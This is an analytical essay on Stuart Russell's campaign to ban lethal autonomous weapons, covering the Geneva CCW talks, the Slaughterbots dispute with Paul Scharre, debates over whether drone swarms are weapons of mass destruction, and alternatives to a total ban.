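# Stuart Russell's "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons: An Education" (2022)

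## The essay and the campaign it recounts

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without further human intervention once someone activates it. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether international law should prohibit such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to the existing rules of war. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty in November 2026 and will continue until 2028.

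Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for a ban through most of that period. He co-wrote the leading textbook on artificial intelligence and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. His essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology* (volume 38, number 3, pages 60 to 65). The subtitle, "An Education", refers to his own. Russell had studied AI for 45 years and had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, but he was new to the diplomacy of conventional weapons. He describes the many ways he tried to persuade governments, mostly without success. He also argues that small autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction, so even the strongest states have a selfish reason to ban them. Russell writes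 as an advocate and partly from memory, and according to other records, he gets a few points wrong.

### What Russell means by autonomy

Russell explains autonomy by comparing an autonomous weapon to a chess program. The programmers write the code and press "start", but they do not choose the moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and it works out from the board which piece to take. An autonomous weapon likewise selects a target using information from its camera that the operator did not have at launch. This requires neither consciousness nor malice. Russell pointed out in a February 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha that a cruise missile is different, because a person designates the coordinates in advance and needs good reason to believe that they mark a legitimate military target.

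Russell defines these weapons as ones that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, and calls this "precisely the UN definition". The wording was widely used, but it was not an agreed UN text, and in 2022 the states negotiating in Geneva had not agreed on any definition. It entered the UN's papers through Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council. Heyns (2013) offered it as a starting point in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and noted that the US Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch both endorsed it.

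In December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts, which works on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, still marked the draft wording in its *Rolling text* (2025) as provisional. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a characterization by consensus, which its chair describes in a United Nations transcript from that month as only a "working characterization". The text covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari points out that it leaves much open, such as whether a distant sensor becomes part of a weapon merely because its data could feed into an attack.

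Russell told diplomats in 2015 that defining autonomy was "straight-forward". It probably is for an engineer, but in negotiations the definition determines which weapons a treaty would cover, and governments have chosen their definitions accordingly. Russell told a committee of the UK Parliament that Britain had promised never to develop autonomous weapons but had defined them so narrowly that the promise ruled out only "weapons that may never exist".

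Russell's proposed ban is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. It would not cover other military uses of AI, some of which he thinks could be beneficial, such as better detection of surprise attacks. The ban would also exclude remotely piloted drones, because a human flies them, and antimissile systems, which are autonomous but shoot at missiles rather than people. He does not object to defence research in general. He worries mainly about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack human beings directly. However, a total ban as he understands it would seem to cover autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft as well, since he treats allowing them as a concession.

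### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the Geneva Conventions of 1949, already applies to all weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons first invoked its principle of distinction, which prohibits armed forces from directing attacks at civilians and from using weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

Separate treaties deal with particular kinds of weapon. One is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which Russell's essay loosely counts among the Geneva Conventions. It is a framework treaty with five protocols, and states can add more. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, which states agreed to before any army had fielded them.

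The laser ban helps to explain how autonomous weapons came to be discussed at the CCW. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament, recounts this in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell in the magazine's next issue. Heyns had written his report for a human rights body, and arms control officials do not normally read such reports. Kane brought it to the attention of member states and then looked for a "home" for the discussion. Because the CCW already had the laser ban, it seemed to everyone a perfect fit. It also decided by consensus, so any one member could block a decision.

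### From an email to Geneva

Russell became involved by accident. He sat on Human Rights Watch's Northern California committee, and in February 2013 the organisation emailed to ask for his support in a new campaign. After four decades of investigating atrocities by humans, it was warning that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers. Russell writes that he got over his confusion and suggested that computer scientists might first adopt a professional code with a rule against designing "algorithms that can decide to kill humans". He thought any normal person would agree, but says he soon learned that people don't associate the words "sensible" and "normal" with arms control.

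Russell told the story differently to Zeta Alpha a year after the essay. In that version, he took the claim that robots could not tell civilians from combatants as something of an insult to AI researchers, who could surely solve that problem. After more thought, he wrote back that he disagreed with the campaign's arguments but supported a ban anyway, because swarms of such weapons would amount to weapons of mass destruction. He may have written more than once, but the later version is suspiciously neat because it places in 2013 an argument that the essay shows him working out for a speech in 2015.

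The essay also gets the origin of the toy-gun argument backwards. Russell writes that Human Rights Watch's report grew out of a 2013 UN warning, but the organisation published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, and Heyns cited it in his own report the following April. The emphasis on accidental targeting therefore passed from the campaigners to the UN.

Russell now considers the emphasis on inaccuracy a strategic mistake. That objection weakens as autonomous weapons become more accurate, and at some point it becomes a reason to adopt them. American and British delegates have made this kind of argument in Geneva, claiming that automated target identification can reduce the risk to civilians. Russell replies that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even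 if each weapon recognises its target well.

Russell had his first chance to steer the discussion in April 2015, when CCW members held their second meeting of experts on the subject. Ninety countries attended, but they had no mandate to negotiate, only to discuss. According to Kane, few of the delegates knew the field, and she remembers Russell patiently answering many questions. Another invited expert, from the AI company DeepMind, decided not to make the journey for a 30-minute slot.

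Russell spoke on the first afternoon. He had to explain autonomy, judge whether anyone could build lethal autonomous weapons, and weigh the case for and against them. He found it odd that arms control groups and 20 Nobel peace laureates were saying the weapons might arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He sided with the roboticists because small aircraft, software that tracks people on video, machine tactics and suitable munitions all existed already, and he saw no great difficulty in combining them.

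The case against autonomous weapons was harder to pitch. Campaigners had legal arguments, such as the worry that nobody would be accountable for a machine's crimes, and moral arguments based on the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. Russell took these arguments seriously and was struck by how seriously senior officers took them, but he doubted that they would sway the governments that mattered, which distrusted one another's morality. So he appealed to national self-interest instead, arguing that the technology would lead to weapons so cheap and numerous that they would threaten every state.

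A campaigner who also spoke at the meeting wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell "scared the assembled diplomats out of their tailored pants". Russell showed a clip of small drones building a structure together, and told the audience that tiny drones with little firepower could aim for the eyes. He criticised the whole debate for dwelling on near-term weapons instead of the end point of the arms race. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, spoke on the same panel to balance Russell's view. Scharre agreed that many of the dangers were real, and proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for the weapons.

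Russell writes that after his speech he was extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. *Report on Activities* (2015), a record of the week by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists Cuba and Pakistan among the states repeating an earlier call for a ban, so Russell had not converted those two. The United States and Israel openly kept the option of acquiring the weapons. Britain declared that it had no plans ever to acquire them but still would not support new law. Both Britain and the United States pointed to national legal reviews of new weapons. Russell suspects that the cool reception came from realpolitik, a wish to stay ahead of any enemy that might develop AI weapons. The positions in Wareham's record fit this guess fairly well. China's position was less clear. Its delegation called the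 prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by such weapons worrisome, and The New Atlantis reports that it cited Russell's own warnings about uncontrolled AI.

### The open letter and the film

During questions in Geneva, a campaign group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had asked Russell where the AI community stood. An answer came in July 2015 as an open letter calling for a ban, which built on Russell's comment in *Nature*, *Take a stand on AI weapons* (2015). The signatories included 4,667 AI researchers, among them almost all the field's leaders by Russell's reckoning, and nearly 27,000 other people. A smaller group of senior scientists wrote directly to President Obama and to David Cameron, the British prime minister. Newspapers around the world covered the open letter, and the *Financial Times* endorsed a ban. The letter showed that a large part of the profession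 cared, but Russell does not name any government that changed its position because of it.

Russell thought part of the trouble was that journalists kept illustrating the subject with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. The image led readers to treat autonomous weapons as science fiction, and it suggested the wrong danger, a computer network that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. The essay places this realisation after the open letter, but he had already complained about the image in his Geneva talk, where he called such a robot "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build.

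Russell's remedy was a film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), which he made with the effects company Space Digital and funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms manufacturer gives a sales pitch for a tiny quadcopter and shows how it can carry out selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers strike the US Congress, university students in several countries, and others. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views online. An article on CNN called it the most nightmarish film of the year. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real, while the Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissed the film as science fiction. Russell was pleased to see stills from the film gradually replace images of the Terminator in the press. The film plainly worked as publicity, but in Geneva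 the American and Russian governments kept arguing that a ban was unnecessary.

By late 2019 Russell had concluded that stating one's position more energetically does not help "when the others have all the cards". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited a small group to his house in Boston, including advocates and opponents of a ban and people from AI, the military and diplomacy. They seemed to make no progress for a while, but then began to consider compromises, chiefly a ban on only the smallest weapons. Russell also kept campaigning publicly. In 2021 he published articles in the *Financial Times* and, with Tegmark and two others, in *IEEE Spectrum*. He also joined a panel discussion for a *Slaughterbots* sequel, which, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021), the institute timed for that year's CCW session.

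Russell concludes that in arms control, arguments on the merits play "at best a secondary role" and can even hurt one's cause. His own story supports this more strongly than he spells out, since the states that cheered him in 2015 had already made up their minds, and it seems the others had too. Kane reached a similar view from inside the UN. After nine years, states had gathered around political positions, and she expected more from public pressure than from further debate.

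Russell then turned to his own profession. He wants the societies that represent AI and robotics researchers to take a position, as physicists did on nuclear weapons and biologists on biological ones. When he wrote, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 400,000 members, was working on a policy, and he was assembling a task force for the Association for Computing Machinery. He told Zeta Alpha that his model is chemistry, where the major societies support the treaty against chemical weapons and do not allow their members to work on such weapons. Some computer scientists object that they cannot control how others use their inventions, and Russell replies that doing nothing is a vote for continued development.

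## Whether autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction

Russell's appeal to national self-interest depends on a forecast about where the technology will lead. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay he predicts "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He does not lay the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. By 2015 engineers had all the components of an autonomous weapon, and combining them would not be difficult.
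2. A weapon that has no human operator can be very small and very cheap.
3. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, only production limits how many one person can launch at once.
4. Software can pick out victims by traits such as age, sex or ethnicity.
5. Therefore one person with enough of these weapons could kill a million people of a chosen kind with a single command.

Russell thinks it self-evident that anything with which someone could do this is a weapon of mass destruction.

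Russell's claim about components, which he had already made in Geneva, is the best supported. In 2015 engineers could choose from quadcopters 3 centimetres to a metre across, fixed-wing aircraft, self-driving vehicles and armed boats. Robots could map the inside of a building, programs made tactical decisions in multiplayer video games, and remotely piloted drones carried missiles and machine guns. Russell thinks a weapon is easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas armies would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time.

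The argument depends on autonomous weapons not needing human supervisors. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell compared them to Google, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people. A thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers, but a thousand autonomous weapons might need only one person to launch them. For the same reason, he worries much less about autonomous tanks. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said that a new American tank costs about $9 million and that there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city".

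Russell believes scalability makes autonomous weapons more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. A government that uses a nuclear weapon crosses a line everybody can see, whereas a conflict with autonomous weapons could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone noticing that a catastrophe had begun. The weapons would also leave buildings and industry intact. On the podcast, Russell suggested that a swarm could hold a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and then staying there.

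Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, sees the same property as useful to commanders. His study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), argues that a state could control escalation in a crisis by varying the size of the swarm. That is plausible for a government that wants to keep a conflict small, but it does not answer Russell's worry about a government that doesn't, because other states would have no obvious moment to object as it escalated.

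### The essay's figures

Russell calls his scenario speculative, but he gives enough numbers for a rough check. He imagines a weapon smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them. Together they would carry three tonnes of explosive, a small amount for an army.

A three-gram explosive charge is probably enough to kill a person. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested one on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Russell told Breaking Defense that the Swiss had made some of the weapons and that they worked. That overstates the result, because the centre tested the charge and not an aircraft that finds its own target.

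Russell's figure of a million weapons in one shipping container is a guess about future miniaturisation. A standard 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each weapon 67 cubic centimetres, or a cube about four centimetres on a side, with no allowance for packaging or launch equipment. Quadcopters of that size exist, but Russell does not show that one could fly any distance, recognise a person and attack. His real example, the Turkish Kargu-2, is the size of a dinner plate. His conclusion does not depend on the figure, though, because a state able to make a million such weapons could presumably use more containers.

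Russell also says that an 80% success rate would be no obstacle, since an attacker could send three weapons instead of one. If failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. But identical weapons running identical software will often fail for the same reason, such as fog, a net or a hat that confuses the camera. In the worst case, they always fail together and the success rate stays at 80%. Sending three weapons per person also cuts the number of people that a million weapons could target to about 333,000.

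Russell also does not say whether, if 80% of the weapons succeed, the other 20% miss or kill somebody else. Sending more weapons would make up for misses but would add to any mistaken killings, so the calculation supports his claim about mass killing more than his claim about selectivity.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, who spoke alongside Russell in Geneva in 2015, became the main critic of the film that Russell based on this scenario. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but rejected four assumptions as questionable or fanciful. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes them: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military weapons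 away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre was most scornful about defences. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He later told Breaking Defense that high-powered microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets would work too, and that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. He conceded that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that no government could prevent it, but he doubted they could do so on the scale the film depicts.

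Russell replied in January 2018 together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. In later interviews Russell agreed with Scharre that mass production was the remaining barrier, but he expected manufacturers to overcome it if production stayed legal. Swarms could then become as easy to obtain as assault rifles. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he pointed out that private owners hold about 75 million Kalashnikovs, and said it was naive to think that only well-trained Western armies would have autonomous weapons. Terrorists have struggled with chemical and biological weapons partly because no company sells them, whereas companies already sell autonomous weapons.

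Kallenborn accepted this for simple quadcopters but thought it less likely for large, sophisticated systems. His favourite example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had perhaps a billion dollars but failed to make botulinum toxin, and a member who fell into a vat of what it believed was the toxin was unharmed.

Russell's answer on defences is weaker. His essay never discusses how a city or an army might protect itself against a swarm, although his conclusion depends on most of the weapons getting through. Scharre may also have been too confident. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 systems on sale for countering aerial drones, but calls their relative effectiveness uncertain. He also describes a simulation in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four hit it, though jamming could reduce that number. Nicholas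 Weaver, a computer security researcher who develops low-cost autonomous drones, calls defence against them "a hard research problem" and says he fears the slaughterbots are coming.

Scharre's rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, appeared in February 2018 and narrowed the disagreement. He observed that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about how politics and institutions will respond. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. Scharre expected larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate, but he thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would count as mass destruction.

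By then Scharre and Russell were partly talking about different attackers. Scharre's doubts about terrorists do not weaken Russell's argument to governments, which holds equally well if the weapons belong to a hostile state.

### Selective killing and mass destruction

One objection to classing autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction is that they pick their victims, while weapons of mass destruction normally kill whoever is in the area. Scharre raised a version of this objection when he remarked that the drones in the film were fairly discriminate.

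The question is difficult partly because "weapon of mass destruction" has no agreed definition. According to Kallenborn, one scholar found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which excludes drones however many people they kill. Others go by the number of deaths, and would include the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UN General Assembly's definition names the familiar types and adds future weapons "comparable in destructive effect", so it could include drone swarms, depending on how destructive they are.

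Kallenborn argued that people treat weapons of mass destruction as a special category because they do exceptional harm, raise exceptional moral objections, and kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. A drone swarm can reach any threshold of harm because its owner can keep adding drones. Its bullets and explosives are ordinary, so it does not kill by unusual means. The moral objection applies only to swarms that choose their own targets. Kallenborn thought that existing software could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, a soldier from an armed farmer, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not.

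Russell and Kallenborn both classify autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, but for nearly opposite reasons. Russell fears them because they can choose among people, while Kallenborn groups them with poison gas partly because they choose badly. If recognition improves, Kallenborn's moral argument becomes weaker, as he admits, but the weapons become more dangerous in Russell's view.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a weapon can select people without obeying the principle of distinction. That principle requires judging whether somebody is a combatant, which depends on conduct and context that a camera may miss. Someone who wants to kill all the men in a city, or everyone who looks a certain way, can use cruder criteria and accept many mistakes. Kallenborn himself warns that ethnic markers are often visible and that swarms might attract states bent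 on genocide. A swarm too inaccurate for lawful war could therefore still be accurate enough for a massacre. Russell's essay passes over the limits of such selection, since software cannot see a person's religion and could only guess at an age of 12 or 60. Wrong guesses would lead to the deaths of people the attacker did not mean to target, but the result would still be a mass killing.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn estimated that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he could not imagine them matching the largest nuclear weapons. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, START's announcement of a talk he gave, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons, and possibly small nuclear weapons. In his Air Force study, he judges that swarms would be highly effective against infantry and unprotected civilians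 but a poor strategic deterrent, because an enemy with good defences might not believe the threat. This somewhat weakens Russell's appeal to the strongest states, since the threat would be greatest to their civilians and rather less to their nuclear forces or hardened bases.

### The forecast since 2017

In 2017, the Russian ambassador dismissed Russell's film as science fiction and said that such weapons could not exist "for another 25 or 30 years". Russell recalls answering that three good graduate students, perhaps with help from robotics colleagues, could build one as a term project.

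Russell's main evidence against the ambassador is the Kargu-2, a multicopter from the Turkish manufacturer STM that flies at 90 miles per hour and carries three pounds of explosive. He writes that in Libya in 2020, Kargus "autonomously" pursued the retreating fighters of one faction. He takes this from a 2021 report by UN experts, but the word "autonomously" is his own. The phrase he quotes, "hunted down and remotely engaged", could equally describe a drone with a human operator. The UN experts described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but they did not establish that it had attacked anyone in that mode, or that anyone had died as a result. STM had advertised autonomous attack and face recognition, yet its chief executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pushed the button, and the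 company had an interest in both statements.

Libya is therefore decent evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode had reached a battlefield, but it does little to show that the weapon had killed anyone autonomously. Russell also says the attacks violated the rule of military necessity because the fighters were in full retreat. This legal claim is doubtful, since retreating soldiers who have not surrendered generally remain lawful targets.

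The war in Ukraine has provided much better evidence about cost and numbers. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, drones that cost about $500 have made much heavier equipment increasingly obsolete, and drone strikes cause 80% of casualties. These figures are second-hand, but they leave little doubt that states will mass-produce small flying weapons. Scharre doubted that governments would make them as weapons of mass destruction, and he has been right so far, since governments make them for the battlefield. Russell's argument depends only on the existence of factories that can mass-produce the weapons, whatever their original purpose.

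Scharre's confidence in countermeasures has also held up fairly well. The same essay reports that 75% of drones never reach their targets, because of jamming, guns, nets, microwave weapons and interceptor drones. At that rate an attacker still spends only about $2,000 on drones for each one that arrives. But if each drone has a 25% chance, and they fail independently, three drones give only a 58% chance that at least one arrives, and it takes 17 to reach Russell's 99.2%. Civilians far from the front would have little of this protection, so the 75% figure applies more to attacks on armies than to the massacres Russell has in mind. Defence can also cost far more than attack. The essay notes that the United States has spent millions of dollars to intercept Iranian-designed Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands.

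The number of drones has grown faster than their autonomy. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, people still fly most small drones in Ukraine by radio link or fibre-optic cable, and software takes over only for the last part of the attack. A drone whose pilot has already chosen the target falls outside Russell's definition because it does not select the target itself. A human is still needed to tell enemies from friends amid camouflage and decoys. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the Ukraine war, but he may be counting weapons that others would call semi-autonomous. He also thinks it unlikely that the technology by itself can tell civilians from soldiers.

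Defences against drones nevertheless create strong pressure towards full autonomy. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that makes its own decisions doesn't need that link. Countermeasures may well have both delayed the weapons Russell fears and given armies a reason to develop them. Kallenborn adds that human operators cannot keep track of very large numbers of drones in combat.

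Nobody has publicly demonstrated a large group of armed drones that coordinates an attack and chooses its own human victims. Many impressive displays are poor evidence of this ability. Russell mentions shows with more than 3,000 quadcopters. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites Intel's 2018 display of 2,018 drones, and in his Air Force study he uses the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics to illustrate how a swarm behaves. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that the Olympic drones followed programmed paths and did not interact. The same was true of an Indian military demonstration, while a reported Turkish "swarm" attack in Syria used remotely controlled aircraft.

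Drone swarms already exist. The US Defense Department tested 103 small unarmed drones that made decisions collectively, and Kallenborn writes in *Swarming Drones* that Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021. However, drones can collaborate without deciding whom to kill.

Russell acknowledged this gap in 2021. He knew of no weapons on sale that could fight in large numbers as a single unit, and he almost wondered why the publicly known technology was not further along. He thought a crash programme with enough money and talent could produce such swarms in less than two years. None has appeared in public since, but this does not refute his estimate, which depended on somebody starting the programme. The Russian ambassador's forecast soon proved wrong for single weapons with an autonomous attack mode, but it could still prove right for the coordinated swarms in the film, because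 the period it covers does not end until the 2040s.

Indiscriminate drone attacks may be possible sooner than the selective ones Russell describes. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that killing civilians at random takes a much less capable drone than destroying defended military targets, so a state or group with that aim would not have to wait for better recognition. Several readers replied that anyone who wanted to kill at random already has cheaper means, and that terrorists would struggle to complete such a project in secret. One of them thought weak states would be more likely buyers, since a large fleet could deter a stronger enemy with the threat of retaliation. Others could notice production on that scale, which is also why Russell thinks inspectors could catch a state that tried to build such a fleet covertly.

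## A total ban and the alternatives to it

People who share Russell's fear of drone swarms can still reject his solution. Proposals range from no new treaty to a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, and Russell has considered more than one of them.

### Relying on existing law

Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, set out the American case against a ban in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He argues that the law of war already binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, and that states should enforce it by reviewing every new weapon before deploying it. American reviewers look at where the weapon will operate, what tactics it requires and which rules of engagement will apply. If a weapon fails the review, the military redesigns it or does without it. Russia similarly holds that "faithful implementation" of existing law can address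 the concerns, according to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*.

Ford also denies that a human must control a weapon at the moment it attacks. A fighter pilot already depends on software that combines radar, infrared and radio signals from aircraft too far away to see. If the display shows that an enemy is about to fire, almost any pilot will fire first. Ford concludes that people's judgement in designing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control over it at any given moment. He thinks lethal autonomy could be acceptable in a desert tank battle or between underwater vehicles. Those examples are reasonable, but they are all far from civilians and none involves a small weapon that hunts people, so they are a better argument for exempting some autonomous weapons from a ban than for having no ban.

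The United States goes further and has told other governments that autonomous weapons could create "entirely new capabilities" for reducing civilian casualties. In the same statement, which O'Connell quotes in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, it said that states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* reports that some people even think developing the weapons might be a moral duty, because machines would commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

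Russell calls civilian protection perhaps the most serious argument for autonomous weapons. He doubts that software in 2015 could recognise legitimate targets better than people could, but he accepts that it has improved since. He replies that the argument assumes armies will use the weapons as they now use drones. Total civilian deaths depend on the number of attacks as well as the average number of deaths in each. If better recognition halves the deaths per attack, but cheap weapons lead to four times as many attacks, twice as many civilians die. Nobody knows whether attacks would increase that much, but the war in Ukraine shows that armies will use cheap drones in enormous numbers.

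Russell is more dismissive of the idea that robot armies could spare soldiers by fighting each other. He says that if this worked, countries could settle wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction.

Other governments doubt that national reviews are enough. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Austria argued in 2019 that the reviews do not create an international standard because each state reviews its own weapons at its own discretion. A panel of scientists added that reviewers may struggle to assess components that rely on machine learning.

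Ford's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. If a weapon has a communications link, inspectors would have to understand its software to know whether a human makes the decisions. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for a Washington think tank, add that a state could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. But Ford's own proposal has the same problem. He wants China and Russia to review their weapons more carefully, but other countries would have no better way to check whether they had.

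### The humanitarian and moral case

In 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted a treaty proposal that a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School had drafted. Human Rights Watch (2020) expects the stigma from such a treaty to also influence states that refuse to join and armed groups.

Ford's paper supports Russell's view that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake. Ford writes that if the complaint is that machines cannot make correct decisions, testing could settle the question. Russell thinks both sides have talked too much about accuracy and too little about how the weapons would change warfare, the balance of power, and the right to "security of person" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

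The campaign's other arguments, including one about accountability, do not depend on how accurate the weapons are. Brazil warned in 2019 that autonomous weapons could weaken the idea that people are legally answerable for their choices. Supporters of the weapons reply that there is no new gap in accountability, because the law can already punish people who launch an attack with criminal intent or through criminal negligence. The governments in Geneva agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under that principle people should answer for an attack, but it could still be hard to prove negligence against a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon would do.

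Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, thinks this unpredictability makes the weapons unlawful. She imagines a weapon that is programmed to attack members of the Islamic State but "learns" to attack protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government describes the protesters in similar terms. Her example depends on the weapon continuing to learn after launch, which an army could prevent by freezing its software.

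Her argument about conscience avoids this weakness. O'Connell compares autonomous weapons to the robots that slaughter cattle, which kill without the involvement of any human conscience once somebody has decided that a group of animals will die. She believes human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill a human being, even if that person decides badly. A commander would need to understand the situation, notice unexpected changes, have time to think and be able to call off the attack. O'Connell acknowledges that this standard amounts to a ban. She bases it on natural law, meaning moral principles that no government can change, so it will not persuade governments that do not believe in such principles.

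The campaign also relies on the Martens Clause, which refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries supported a ban. He also found support in the arms industry and the military. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and pledged that his company would never do it. A year later General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the US military, told Congress he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Neither the British nor the American government later supported a ban, which fits Russell's view that moral arguments alone would not move them.

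### The biological weapons precedent

Russell argues that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make even the United States and Britain less safe. He thinks both countries have already accepted this reasoning for biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would ultimately reduce American security and gave them up unilaterally in 1969. Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention.

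Russell prefers a total ban because it preserves the moral stigma and the principle that machines may not decide whom to kill. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. For example, states may not use even irritant gases in war, although many allow their police to use them.

Some historical evidence supports Russell's case for a total ban. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on exploding bullets, poison gas and blinding lasers have largely held, while early twentieth-century rules that let submarines and bombers attack only some targets collapsed in wartime. Bans can work even when a weapon is useful. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim, yet most states have refrained from using it.

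But the same study concludes that military value matters more than anything else. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, and states keep them because they are decisive. This is a problem for a ban that covers autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, which might also turn out to be decisive. These larger systems are not cheap weapons of mass destruction, so Nixon's reasoning does not apply to them. Russell's argument from self-interest therefore supports a ban on small anti-personnel weapons, and he needs the moral argument to extend the ban to everything else.

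A total ban would also be difficult to define. An article in Communications of the ACM supports a ban but points out that lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons, rather than a weapon itself, and that users would probably hide these features. Blinding lasers were easier to define, and their use was easier to prove.

### Banning only the small ones

The meeting at Max Tegmark's house explored a narrower ban. Russell dates it to late 2019, but it was probably the workshop that Tegmark and two colleagues held on 28 and 29 August. According to Kumar (2019), in *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter*, the organisers wanted to see whether experts with opposing views could agree on "more than a blank page". The group produced a roadmap with ideas for a five-year moratorium, verification, nonproliferation and preventing conflicts from escalating.

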